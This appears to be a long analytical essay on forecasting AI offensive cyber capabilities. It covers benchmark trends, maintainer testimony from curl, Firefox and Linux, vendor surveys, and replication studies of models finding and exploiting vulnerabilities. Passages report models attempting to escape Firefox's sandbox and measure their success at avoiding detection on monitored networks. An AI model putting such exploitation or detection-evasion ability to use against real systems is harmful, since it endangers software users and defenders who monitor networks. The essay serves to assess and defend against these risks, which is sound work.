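The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate estimate by the non-profit Lyptus Research, made with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do half of the tasks that take experts about three hours.

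Three hours is hard to compare with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes because the success rates, tasks and models all differ. The doubling times are easier to compare, and 5.7 months is close to AISI's 4.7.

The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the tasks it had failed, with the token limit raised to 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimated. Some of the gain probably came from the second attempt itself rather than the higher token limit.

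Changes in method can have an even larger effect. Peters (2025), who later founded Lyptus, estimated in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling every five months. On that trend, the horizon would have been about 18 minutes when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but Lyptus' figure for the model was 3.2 hours. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, but the June study allowed only one attempt per task, and Lyptus later improved the human timings. Comparing the two studies directly would give a doubling time of 1.6 months, which no other evidence from before April supports.

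### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's index, which put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, combines its benchmarks into one scale. Indexes of this kind give each model an ability A and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, then choose the values for which

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

comes closest to the published scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models need not have taken the same tests, provided other models' results link those tests together. The ceilings matter here too. Without the ExploitGym correction, the formula would treat impossible tasks as evidence that the models are weak.

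Epoch AI measured that lead against the trend since early 2025. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived around November 2026. The 90% interval for the lead is 3 to 13 months, which corresponds to an arrival between July 2026 and May 2027. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Later results fit the early end of the range. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was within a point of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in OpenAI's table, and The Decoder reported that the model had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5. A second company had roughly caught up in three months. Catching up should have taken longer if Mythos Preview had been an isolated jump on an unchanged trend, so the trend has probably become steeper.

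The index's single number hides several weaknesses. Most of its benchmarks measure exploitation, so "seven months ahead" does not apply to discovery. The tests also allow different numbers of tries: one on ExploitGym, eight on an Anthropic test and sixteen on OpenAI's ranges. And because the index includes AISI's narrow tasks and ranges as well as two tests that Lyptus ran, a forecaster who treats AISI's horizons, Lyptus' horizons and Epoch AI's index as three independent signs of acceleration counts some of the same results twice.

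### Forecasting after a test runs out

When a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. A forecaster should record Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least about eight hours", because entering exactly eight hours would bend any fitted curve downwards. This table projects that lower bound one year ahead under three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Origin | 80% horizon in April 2027 |
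|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's November 2025 estimate | 23 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI's February 2026 estimate | 47 hours |
| 1.3 months | A line from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos Preview | About 4,800 hours |

The last row amounts to more than two years of full-time work and depends on one jump, so it deserves little weight. It should still get some. Suppose the question is whether the horizon will exceed 40 hours by then. A forecaster might put the chance at 15% if the slow trend holds, 60% on the middle one and 97% on the fast one. With weights of 25%, 60% and 15%, the forecast is

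0.25 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.97 ≈ 54%

The forecaster might then go a few points higher, because the starting value was a lower bound.

The width of the interval should reflect past errors. The 4.7-month trend predicted 40 minutes for April, and the result was at least 480, or 12 times as long. An interval that allowed for a factor of two either way would have missed it. AISI has also underestimated progress, despite having private data and early access to models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in which AISI's chief executive said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Thesis9 reports that the institute has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence of a slowdown. Because these errors were all underestimates, the upper side of the interval should be wider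 than the lower side.

The other remedy is to switch to a harder test, but hard tests have been becoming obsolete faster. Cybench was released in 2024 and remained useful until early 2026. ExploitBench appeared in spring 2026, when Anthropic had found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough for Mythos Preview, and Astra had a perfect score by September. Models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Anyone forecasting when a model will solve AISI's next range should assign a substantial probability to it happening the first time the range is used.

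A cyber range with active defenders may take longer to saturate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but its success rate at avoiding detection was only 52%, up from 51%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Scores for avoiding detection can still rise a lot, and they bear directly on whether a model could attack a monitored network.

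## Reading testimony from maintainers and security professionals

A benchmark run ends when the model retrieves the flag or crashes the program. On a real project, maintainers then have to read the bug report, decide whether the flaw could hurt anyone, and fix it.

Maintainers and security professionals are good judges of whether a vulnerability report is true. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covers a February talk by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who described a convincing report from May 2025. The report named a function that did not exist in curl and included fake debugger output. Maintainers also know how long such checks take and whether anyone uses the software in the way that triggers a flaw.

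Maintainers see little of the models behind the reports they receive. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that people who report flaws to curl rarely say which model they used. He therefore can't tell whether a good report came from a better model or a more careful user, or how many runs failed first. Attackers who find a flaw don't report it. In his slides *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman, a long-standing Linux kernel maintainer, puts the mean time before attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and minus 7 days in 2026. The kernel team can't tell from its inbox when attackers strike, so a forecaster should look for the data behind those figures rather than give them extra weight because a maintainer quoted them.

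### Confirmation rates at curl, 2024 to 2026

Stenberg has published figures on curl's security reports for years. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) counted 477 reports as of October. The team had confirmed 73 of them as vulnerabilities, and another 92 described ordinary bugs. His later posts add newer figures.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Plain bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
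| Up to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% | Not given |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | About 43% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

In 2025 curl's confirmation rate fell by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%, but the number of real vulnerabilities reported each month changed much less. Before the fall, six reports a month yielded about 0.9 vulnerabilities. By late spring 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, about double the 2025 rate, so 2025 must have brought roughly 15 a month, which yields about 0.75. Most of the fall in the rate came from a surge in careless reports, so it did not show that AI could not find flaws in curl. By the time of his talk, Stenberg had used AI tools himself to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

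The project had paid $500 to $10,000 for a vulnerability, and Stenberg suspected that the money attracted junk reports. He closed the bounty at the start of February 2026. From March, twice as many reports arrived as in 2025, and the confirmation rate was back to its old level. Closing the bounty may have driven off some of the people who sent junk, so better models may not be the only reason for the recovery. But it can't explain why people sent more good reports once nobody was paying for them. The Linux kernel's maintainers noticed a similar improvement within a few months of curl's.

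Stenberg's forecasts were too low. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by late May he expected at least 60. In November, he reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it that 81 had been confirmed so far. That is more than eight for each month the project accepted reports, compared with about one a month before 2025. The project took no reports in July because the maintainers needed a rest, so a monthly chart would show a dip unrelated to AI.

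Short stretches of the series are noisy. In one week, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability, so one more confirmation would have doubled that week's rate. A week later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was "just a bug".

The November batch of 45 reported vulnerabilities came from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects that ask to join. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as plain bugs. Three were not bugs, and the suggested fix for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it described. By then the team had also raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, because it was tired of far-fetched cases that no user would ever encounter. If two of the 36 plain bugs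 would have met the old standard, the confirmation rate would have been 7/45, or 15.6%, the same as in spring.

The share of reports that describe any real problem is less sensitive to where the team draws that line. It was 35% up to October 2024 and 91% for the OSS-Scanner batch. This comparison exaggerates the general improvement because it sets one company's scan against reports from anyone. Still, the confirmation rate alone would show a decline, from 15% to 11%. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they classed bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

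### One vulnerability from Mythos

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing but never received it. Somebody else ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results on 6 May. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, his team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview wrongly counts that bug as a fourth false positive, a small error but a reason to read the original post.

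Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview "was primarily marketing", but he wrote in the same post that AI tools are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. These views are compatible because he was unimpressed by Mythos Preview compared with other AI tools, which had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. The flood of valid reports came from people using those other tools.

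How strongly does one find count against a leap in discovery? Suppose another scan with an earlier AI tool would have found one new vulnerability on average. If a tool finds μ vulnerabilities on average, and the finds are independent, the probability of exactly one is

μ × e^(−μ)

The probability of this result is 37% for a tool as good as the earlier ones, 27% for one twice as good and 7% for one four times as good. The result therefore favours "no better" over "twice as good" by a factor of only 1.4, and over "four times as good" by a factor of 5. It is consistent with Anthropic's own crash test, in which discoveries per run slightly more than doubled. Stenberg warned that this was one repository and that the model might do much better on others.

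Later reports suggest that curl still had many vulnerabilities to find when Mythos scanned it, although many people attributed the scan's small yield to how thoroughly the code had already been searched. About 30 vulnerabilities were published or pending for 2026 in late May, and the total was 81 by November. If only half of the roughly 50 new ones were already in the code on 6 May, the Mythos scan found about one in 26 of those present. This is not a fair comparison of the model with its rivals, because hundreds of people found the others using many tools and many runs, but it does show that a single scan reveals little about what remains.

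One of the later finds was a high-severity vulnerability, which an Anthropic employee using OSS-Scanner reported on 15 September. In late May, Stenberg had noted that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would bring its next release forward because of the September find. He thought an attack was unlikely to succeed and that an attempt would most probably cause a crash.

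### Mozilla and the 271 Firefox bugs

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience with the same model. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* noted the more than twelvefold increase.

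Mozilla changed its method between the two models, so the factor of twelve does not measure the difference between them. After the first batch from Anthropic, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, the software that lets a model write test cases, run them and discard suspected flaws it can't reproduce. They ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to one file. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement to both the better models and the better harness, and says that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of previously unknown flaws with the new harness.

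Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. April's total consisted of the 271 from Mythos Preview, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, so the model found roughly 308 of the bugs fixed that month, or 73%.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its engineers rate a bug high when a test produces certain kinds of memory error, which they assume a determined attacker could exploit. They seldom check, because they would rather spend the time on repairs, so a high rating does not mean that anyone had a working attack. Most of these bugs would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because it has several layers of defence. The logs also recorded many failed attempts to escape the browser's sandbox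 by a route that had worked for human researchers before Mozilla changed the design to close it.

The counts of 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox and one for curl reflect differences in search methods and definitions as well as in the programs. Mozilla's staff searched their own code with a purpose-built system that ran tests, while curl received a single report from an outsider who relied on reading the code. Curl's team also defines a vulnerability more strictly than Mozilla does.

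Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the project, so it has a stake in the results. But it published a dozen of the bug reports much earlier than usual, which lets outsiders check them. More than 100 people also contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla probably would not have committed that much labour if the bugs weren't real. Its testimony is weaker evidence about the future. Firefox's chief technology officer said in April that defenders could "finally find them all", but two weeks later the engineers wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

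### Linux kernel maintainers

The kernel's maintainers described a shift like curl's. *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*, published in The Register, quotes Kroah-Hartman in March 2026 as saying that months earlier the team had been getting "AI slop", reports that were obviously wrong or poor. Activity around AI and kernel security had "really jumped" in the previous month. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from Willy Tarreau, another maintainer. The kernel's security list got two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week, and between five and ten a day since the start of 2026. Most were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them.

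These figures come from memory rather than logs, and they don't match perfectly. Tarreau attributed the whole rise to ten reports a week to slop, which implies seven or eight bad reports a week. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman estimated about one hallucinated report a week. They may have meant different months, or Tarreau may have included poor reports that weren't hallucinated. Either way, the jump in 2026 is much larger than the difference between their figures.

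By May the complaint was about duplicate reports. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, wrote that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's new documentation says that several researchers often report the same bug on the same day. Counting reports therefore overstates the number of distinct bugs found.

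Duplicates can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one researcher finds 40 flaws and another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first researcher found 20 of the second's 50, or 40%. If the searches were independent, the first probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which puts the total at 40/0.4 = 100. But two people using the same tool tend to find the same flaws even when thousands remain, so this estimate would be too low for the kernel, perhaps by a lot.

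Duplicate reports do suggest that these bugs are accessible to many people. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes Torvalds as saying that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If several honest researchers can find a flaw on the same day, a criminal with the same tools probably can too.

### The survey behind the 9% headline

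In June 2026 several outlets reported that professionals had lost faith in AI security tools. Fadilpašić's *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (2026) presented the survey finding as a measure of trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* also used "trust" in its headline, but its text reported that the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing had fallen from 29% to 9% in a year. OODAloop's *AI Decline?* referred to organisations "willing to rely" on such automation. Cobalt, which sponsored the survey, described a 20-point drop in full automation "as a preferred approach" in its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026).

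Someone who uses an AI tool every day and checks its findings would not be among the 9% who preferred full automation, even if they trusted the tool a good deal. Nearly half of the respondents preferred a hybrid of people and AI. The 20-point drop is too large to be explained by sampling error, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points with about 450 respondents in each year.

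Cobalt sells security testing by human experts. Four weeks after the coverage, Cobalt (2026) launched a product in which its experts direct an AI system, the kind of arrangement respondents had said they preferred. Cobalt chose the questions and which finding to promote, though its commercial interest doesn't make the answers false.

The 455 respondents were security leaders and practitioners. When asked whether their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, 57% of leaders said yes, compared with 15% of practitioners. A forecaster would want the 9% broken down in the same way, since practitioners work more closely with the tools.

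The answers also concern the automated tools that these organisations had encountered by early 2026. Few can have used Mythos Preview, and Cobalt's security chief distinguished "Mythos-class tools" from "the automated scanners we have today". Another much-quoted figure is that 78% had seen automated tools miss flaws, but respondents needed to have seen only one miss to be counted, and human testers miss flaws too. The survey deserves a likelihood ratio barely above 1 for the claim that the best models are poor at finding flaws. It is better evidence that buyers don't want to remove people from testing.

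A second vendor, Pentest-Tools.com, surveyed 158 practitioners that month for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026). All of them used AI-assisted tools, so the survey excluded people who had rejected the tools. ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time* reports that nine in ten of those who had generated findings with AI said the results needed significant manual checking. But just over six in ten said this applied to only 5% to 25% of findings, and 27% said it applied to more than a quarter. The article also quotes a tester who found that 250 of 300 findings were junk. Readers are likely to remember that tester, whose experience was much worse than most.

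Security teams use AI despite distrusting full automation. The SANS Institute (2026), a training organisation, surveyed 536 security and IT staff and concluded that teams had adopted AI faster in 2026 than in any earlier year.

### How much weight to give a witness

A forecaster should first narrow each statement to what the witness handled personally. Stenberg's count of confirmed reports is strong evidence about curl, moderate evidence about similar open-source projects and almost no evidence about what attackers will do next year. His verdict on Mythos Preview rests on one report from a model he did not run, so it deserves less weight than his verdict on the hundreds of reports he has read.

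Testimony also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Stenberg said that one report in 20 or 30 was real, but by April the rate was back to about one in six. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4 in half a year. A six-month-old opinion about what AI can't do therefore describes considerably weaker models, so before using one, a forecaster should look for a newer statement from the same person.

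Witnesses who agree may not be independent. In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing the same flood of good reports, and people from 27 of them said yes. He called the poll unscientific. Projects that had noticed nothing had less reason to answer, and some of the projects share people: Tarreau works on both the Linux kernel and HAProxy, and both are on the list. A standard formula gives the number of independent witnesses that n overlapping ones are worth:

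n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independence to 1 for repetition. With curl included, n is 28. If ρ is 0.5, the 28 projects count as about 1.9 independent ones. If each project's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3 for the claim that AI-assisted reports have become mostly sound, the poll has a ratio of about 3^1.9 ≈ 8. Multiplying all 28 ratios, as if the projects were independent, would give a number in the trillions.

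A speaker's interests can also make a statement more credible. Stenberg sells support for curl and would like more companies to pay for it, so he has a reason to stress how overloaded the project is. But he had also complained in public about AI reports for more than a year, and had nothing obvious to gain by announcing in April that they had become good. Suppose he would have announced this 70% of the time if the reports had really improved and 5% of the time if they had not. The likelihood ratio is then 14, and the same statement from an AI vendor would deserve a lower one.

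## Looking for replications and controlled comparisons

Repeating an experiment provides stronger evidence than hearing from another witness, because the new data could contradict the original result.

### What counts as a replication

Repeating an AI experiment exactly is often impossible. Models give different answers to the same question, companies replace or withdraw versions, and outsiders may have no access to the model. People who say they have reproduced an AI finding can therefore mean different things.

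| What the second team reproduces | What it must keep the same | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same flaw | The software version and any hints | The flaw is real and others can find it |
| The same success rate | Also the model version, tools and budget per run | The first result was not luck or selective reporting |
| The same advantage over another model | Also the total spending on each model | The better model finds more for the money |

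Reproducing a success rate can take many runs. Suppose Mythos Preview finds the OpenBSD flaw on average once in 1,000 runs, which is how many Anthropic made. A team that makes 100 runs would then have a 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% chance of missing the flaw, so its failure would be almost no evidence against Anthropic's report.

People who wanted to check Mythos Preview's showcase findings had no access to the model, so they tested other models on the same flaws. These tests help show whether other models could have made the same findings, but they can't confirm or refute what Mythos Preview did.

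### AISLE's test of small models

The start-up AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. It competes with Anthropic's security work and has an interest in arguing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, made that argument within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which Fort gave eight models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models worked out the whole problem, and another called the code robust.

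A reader then gave the smallest model the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort reran the test on both versions and published the results. Six models, each run three times per version, flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18, so a warning from one of these models has a likelihood ratio of 1/(12/18) = 1.5. If a maintainer thought a function had a 10% chance of being flawed, a warning would raise that to only 14%. The smallest model flagged both versions every time, so its warnings carried no information, while GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary code, because the repaired function in this test looks almost the same as the flawed one.

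The main objection is that AISLE had already done the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received very detailed context, including which code to look at. Fort concedes in a list of caveats that some prompts contained hints and that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan.

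Two other security vendors soon measured how much the narrowing matters. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, eight times each. In 2 of the 40 runs, a model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the mechanism. When the models saw only that function, four of them managed this in 22 of 32 runs. (Semgrep's counts for the fifth, DeepSeek R1, contradict each other.)

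In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw this way in 3 of 3 runs, after missing it in all 8 of Semgrep's whole-file runs. If the procedure made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs is 1 in 165, so the procedure probably automated some of what AISLE had done by hand. GPT-5.4 failed on the same flaw in all 3 runs. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan every time, but had only partial success on two others.

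Vidoc still chose the right file for the models. Scanning a file cost up to $30, so a team that did not know where to look in a program of 1,000 files could spend up to $30,000. It would also have to sort through false alarms from the other 999 files, and Vidoc did not measure those.

Fort argues in reply that a good system narrows the search automatically, so cheap models can examine everything. Vidoc's result supports this for two large models within one file, but not for small models across a whole program. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort also distinguished his "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's real discoveries. The company claims more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects. It later counted three CVEs each for itself and Anthropic in the same FreeBSD release cycle.

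That record is good evidence that a company can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is not evidence that small models can do so, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and CVE credits don't record which model found a flaw or at what cost.

AISLE's test showed that several cheap models could recognise one of Anthropic's showcase flaws once somebody had isolated it, so recognition did not set Mythos Preview apart on that flaw. Fort himself thinks the difference lies in the creative part of exploit development. Cloudflare made a fairer comparison of discovery by running other frontier models through the same software it had used with Mythos Preview. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but Cloudflare gave no count, so a forecaster can't tell how large the remaining gap was.

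### GPT-4 and 15 known vulnerabilities

An earlier dispute concerned an experiment that outsiders could not rerun. In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that they had given GPT-4 tools and the published descriptions of 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet patched. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%), while nine other models and two open-source scanners exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%).

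A flaw counted toward the 87% if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from about 60% to 98%. The sample was also not random, since it included only flaws in open-source software that the team could reproduce. The scanners' score of zero is weak evidence too because, according to the paper, those tools cannot exploit flaws on their own and several of the 15 flaws were unsuitable for them.

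The drop to 7% mixes the ability to identify a flaw with the ability to exploit it. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. For the 11 flaws published after its training data ended, the paper reports that it identified 55.6%, but no whole number of flaws out of 11 gives that percentage. Readers could have resolved the discrepancy with the data, but Fang and colleagues did not release the agent's code or outputs. At OpenAI's request, they also withheld the prompts from the public, offering them only to people who asked.

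The security specialist Chris Rohlf had already criticized the group's previous paper, in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024), for making no comparison with existing tools. His main objection to the new paper, in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), was that the agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and linked from the official catalogue entries, and concluded that GPT-4 had probably fetched and adapted other people's exploits.

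The obvious check was to rerun the same agent without web search, but Rohlf did not have the agent. The group's follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), used several cooperating agents and gave them no descriptions of the flaws. *AutoPentest* (2025) reports that the group also stopped its agents from looking up the flaws online. That restriction answered part of Rohlf's objection, though with a different agent and different flaws.

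A team that included Fang later released a public test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), with 40 critical flaws in web applications, each with a working reference exploit and an automatic grader. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tried to reproduce 841 published flaws with a system called CVE-Genie, at an average cost of $2.77 each. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists CVE-Bench scores over time, including OpenAI's result for GPT-5.3-Codex.

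| Test | Flaws | Description given | Attempts per flaw | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | Yes | 5 | 87% |
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | No | 5 | 7% |
| Teams of agents, 2024 | 15 | No | 5 | 53% |
| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | 40 | Yes | 5 | 13% |
| CVE-Bench, March 2025 | 40 | No | 5 | 10% |
| CVE-Genie, 2025 | 841 | Yes, with other published material | Not comparable | 51% |
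| GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench, February 2026 | 34 | No | 1 | 90% |

Agents did not match the 87% on CVE-Bench a year later, even with five attempts and the descriptions. The original figure could still be correct, because the flaws, agents and graders all differed, but the 15 hand-picked flaws were a poor guide to critical web flaws in general. The rise from 10% to 90% is not a controlled comparison either, because OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the first version of the test, in which auditors later found problems. Those differences are unlikely to account for the 80-point rise, especially as GPT-5.3-Codex had one attempt per flaw instead of five.

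A later test shows how much a public example can help. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) ran agents 495 times with a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) and 495 times without one. The agents succeeded in 22.8% of runs with it and 7.5% without. Rohlf was therefore right that web access could have raised GPT-4's score a lot. He limited his scepticism to the models of the time, and anyone who kept applying it to later models would have been badly wrong by February 2026.

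### Echo's comparison of three models

In November 2026, Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 the same open-source code, search software and validation process. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes Echo as a software supply chain company, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that finding flaws is only the start of the work. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings in three widely used projects. After Echo removed duplicates, false positives and other invalid reports, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 in two models' findings and one in all three.

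The overlap can be used to estimate how many issues all three models missed, as with the two researchers' lists of kernel flaws. Suppose the code contains N flaws and each model independently finds each flaw with probability p. The expected numbers are:

- found by no model: N(1 − p)³
- found by exactly one: 3Np(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)

Squaring the second expression and dividing by three times the third gives the first. The estimated number missed is therefore 100²/(3 × 20) ≈ 167. Ecologists use the same method, called Chao2, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In its usual form, the estimated total is

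121 + (2/3) × (100²/40) ≈ 288

The standard 95% interval is wide, from about 210 to 420, because the estimate depends heavily on the 20 issues that exactly two models found. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice some are much easier, and models tend to overlap on those, which makes the estimate too low.
- The models search independently. If similar training leads them to the same flaws, the estimate is again too low. If each specialises in a different kind of flaw, it is too high.
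- Echo recognised every duplicate. Each one it missed would turn a shared finding into two separate ones and raise the estimate.
- All 121 issues are real. False positives that slipped through would mostly come from one model, and the formula squares that number.

The last assumption matters most, since Echo is still disclosing the issues to maintainers. If 30 of the 100 single-model findings were false, the estimate would be 91 + (2/3) × (70²/40) ≈ 173. Removing a quarter of the findings would therefore cut the estimate by 40%. The models' severity ratings had already proved unreliable, because they rated 55 issues high or critical and Echo's tests confirmed 31 at high severity.

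Echo concluded that a defender using one model might never find a flaw that an attacker finds with another. But the equations above also give p = 1/6, and with 288 flaws they predict 100 found once, 20 found twice and 1.3 found three times. Three runs of a single model that finds each flaw one time in six would produce almost exactly Echo's pattern. To show that the models differ in which flaws they tend to find, Echo would need to run each one several times and compare the overlap between models with the overlap between runs of the same model.

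Other tests suggest that results vary both between runs of the same model and between models. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most of the models, pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that four models together caught far more categories of vulnerability than any one of them alone.

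Echo used the same set-up for each model but did not equalise spending. The search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 produced the most validated findings, but the same money would have paid for almost 14 runs of GLM-5.3. The comparison therefore does not show which model finds the most per dollar. Extra runs of GLM-5.3 would also have produced more false alarms to sort out.

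### Tests with a known number of flaws

The total number of flaws behind the 77% discovery rate in DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge is known because the organisers planted them. Echo's total has to be estimated. Its three models found 42% of the flaws if the total is 288, or 53% if 30 findings were false and the total is 173.

Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so a forecaster should not expect the same 77% on ordinary software. The contest also turned up unplanted flaws, but these can't be included in the rate because nobody knows how many there were in total. In a contest like this, the organisers could also test the overlap method by calculating Chao2 from three systems' findings and comparing the estimate with the number of flaws they had planted.

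With a known set of flaws, testers can measure both recall, the share of the flaws that a model finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* measured both for flaws like Loanbook's missing check. Of 17 configurations, Mythos ranked fifth on precision, at 80.0%, but fifteenth on recall, at 13.9%. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% of the flaws with slightly lower precision.

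Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, so the low recall is weaker evidence against Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities than it looks. The product could have lowered recall, since it might report only high-confidence findings. Semgrep found that the surrounding software changed results more than the choice of model did.

### When a repaired program still fails

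Tests of AI-written patches need a definition of success too. Many run the patched program on one input that used to crash it and count the repair as successful if it no longer crashes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks on one such test. The model may have remembered the published fixes, or blocked the tested crash without repairing its cause.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared how AI patches for 112 historical bugs from 84 projects performed against the crashing input and against the tests that each project's developers had added with the real fix.

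| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

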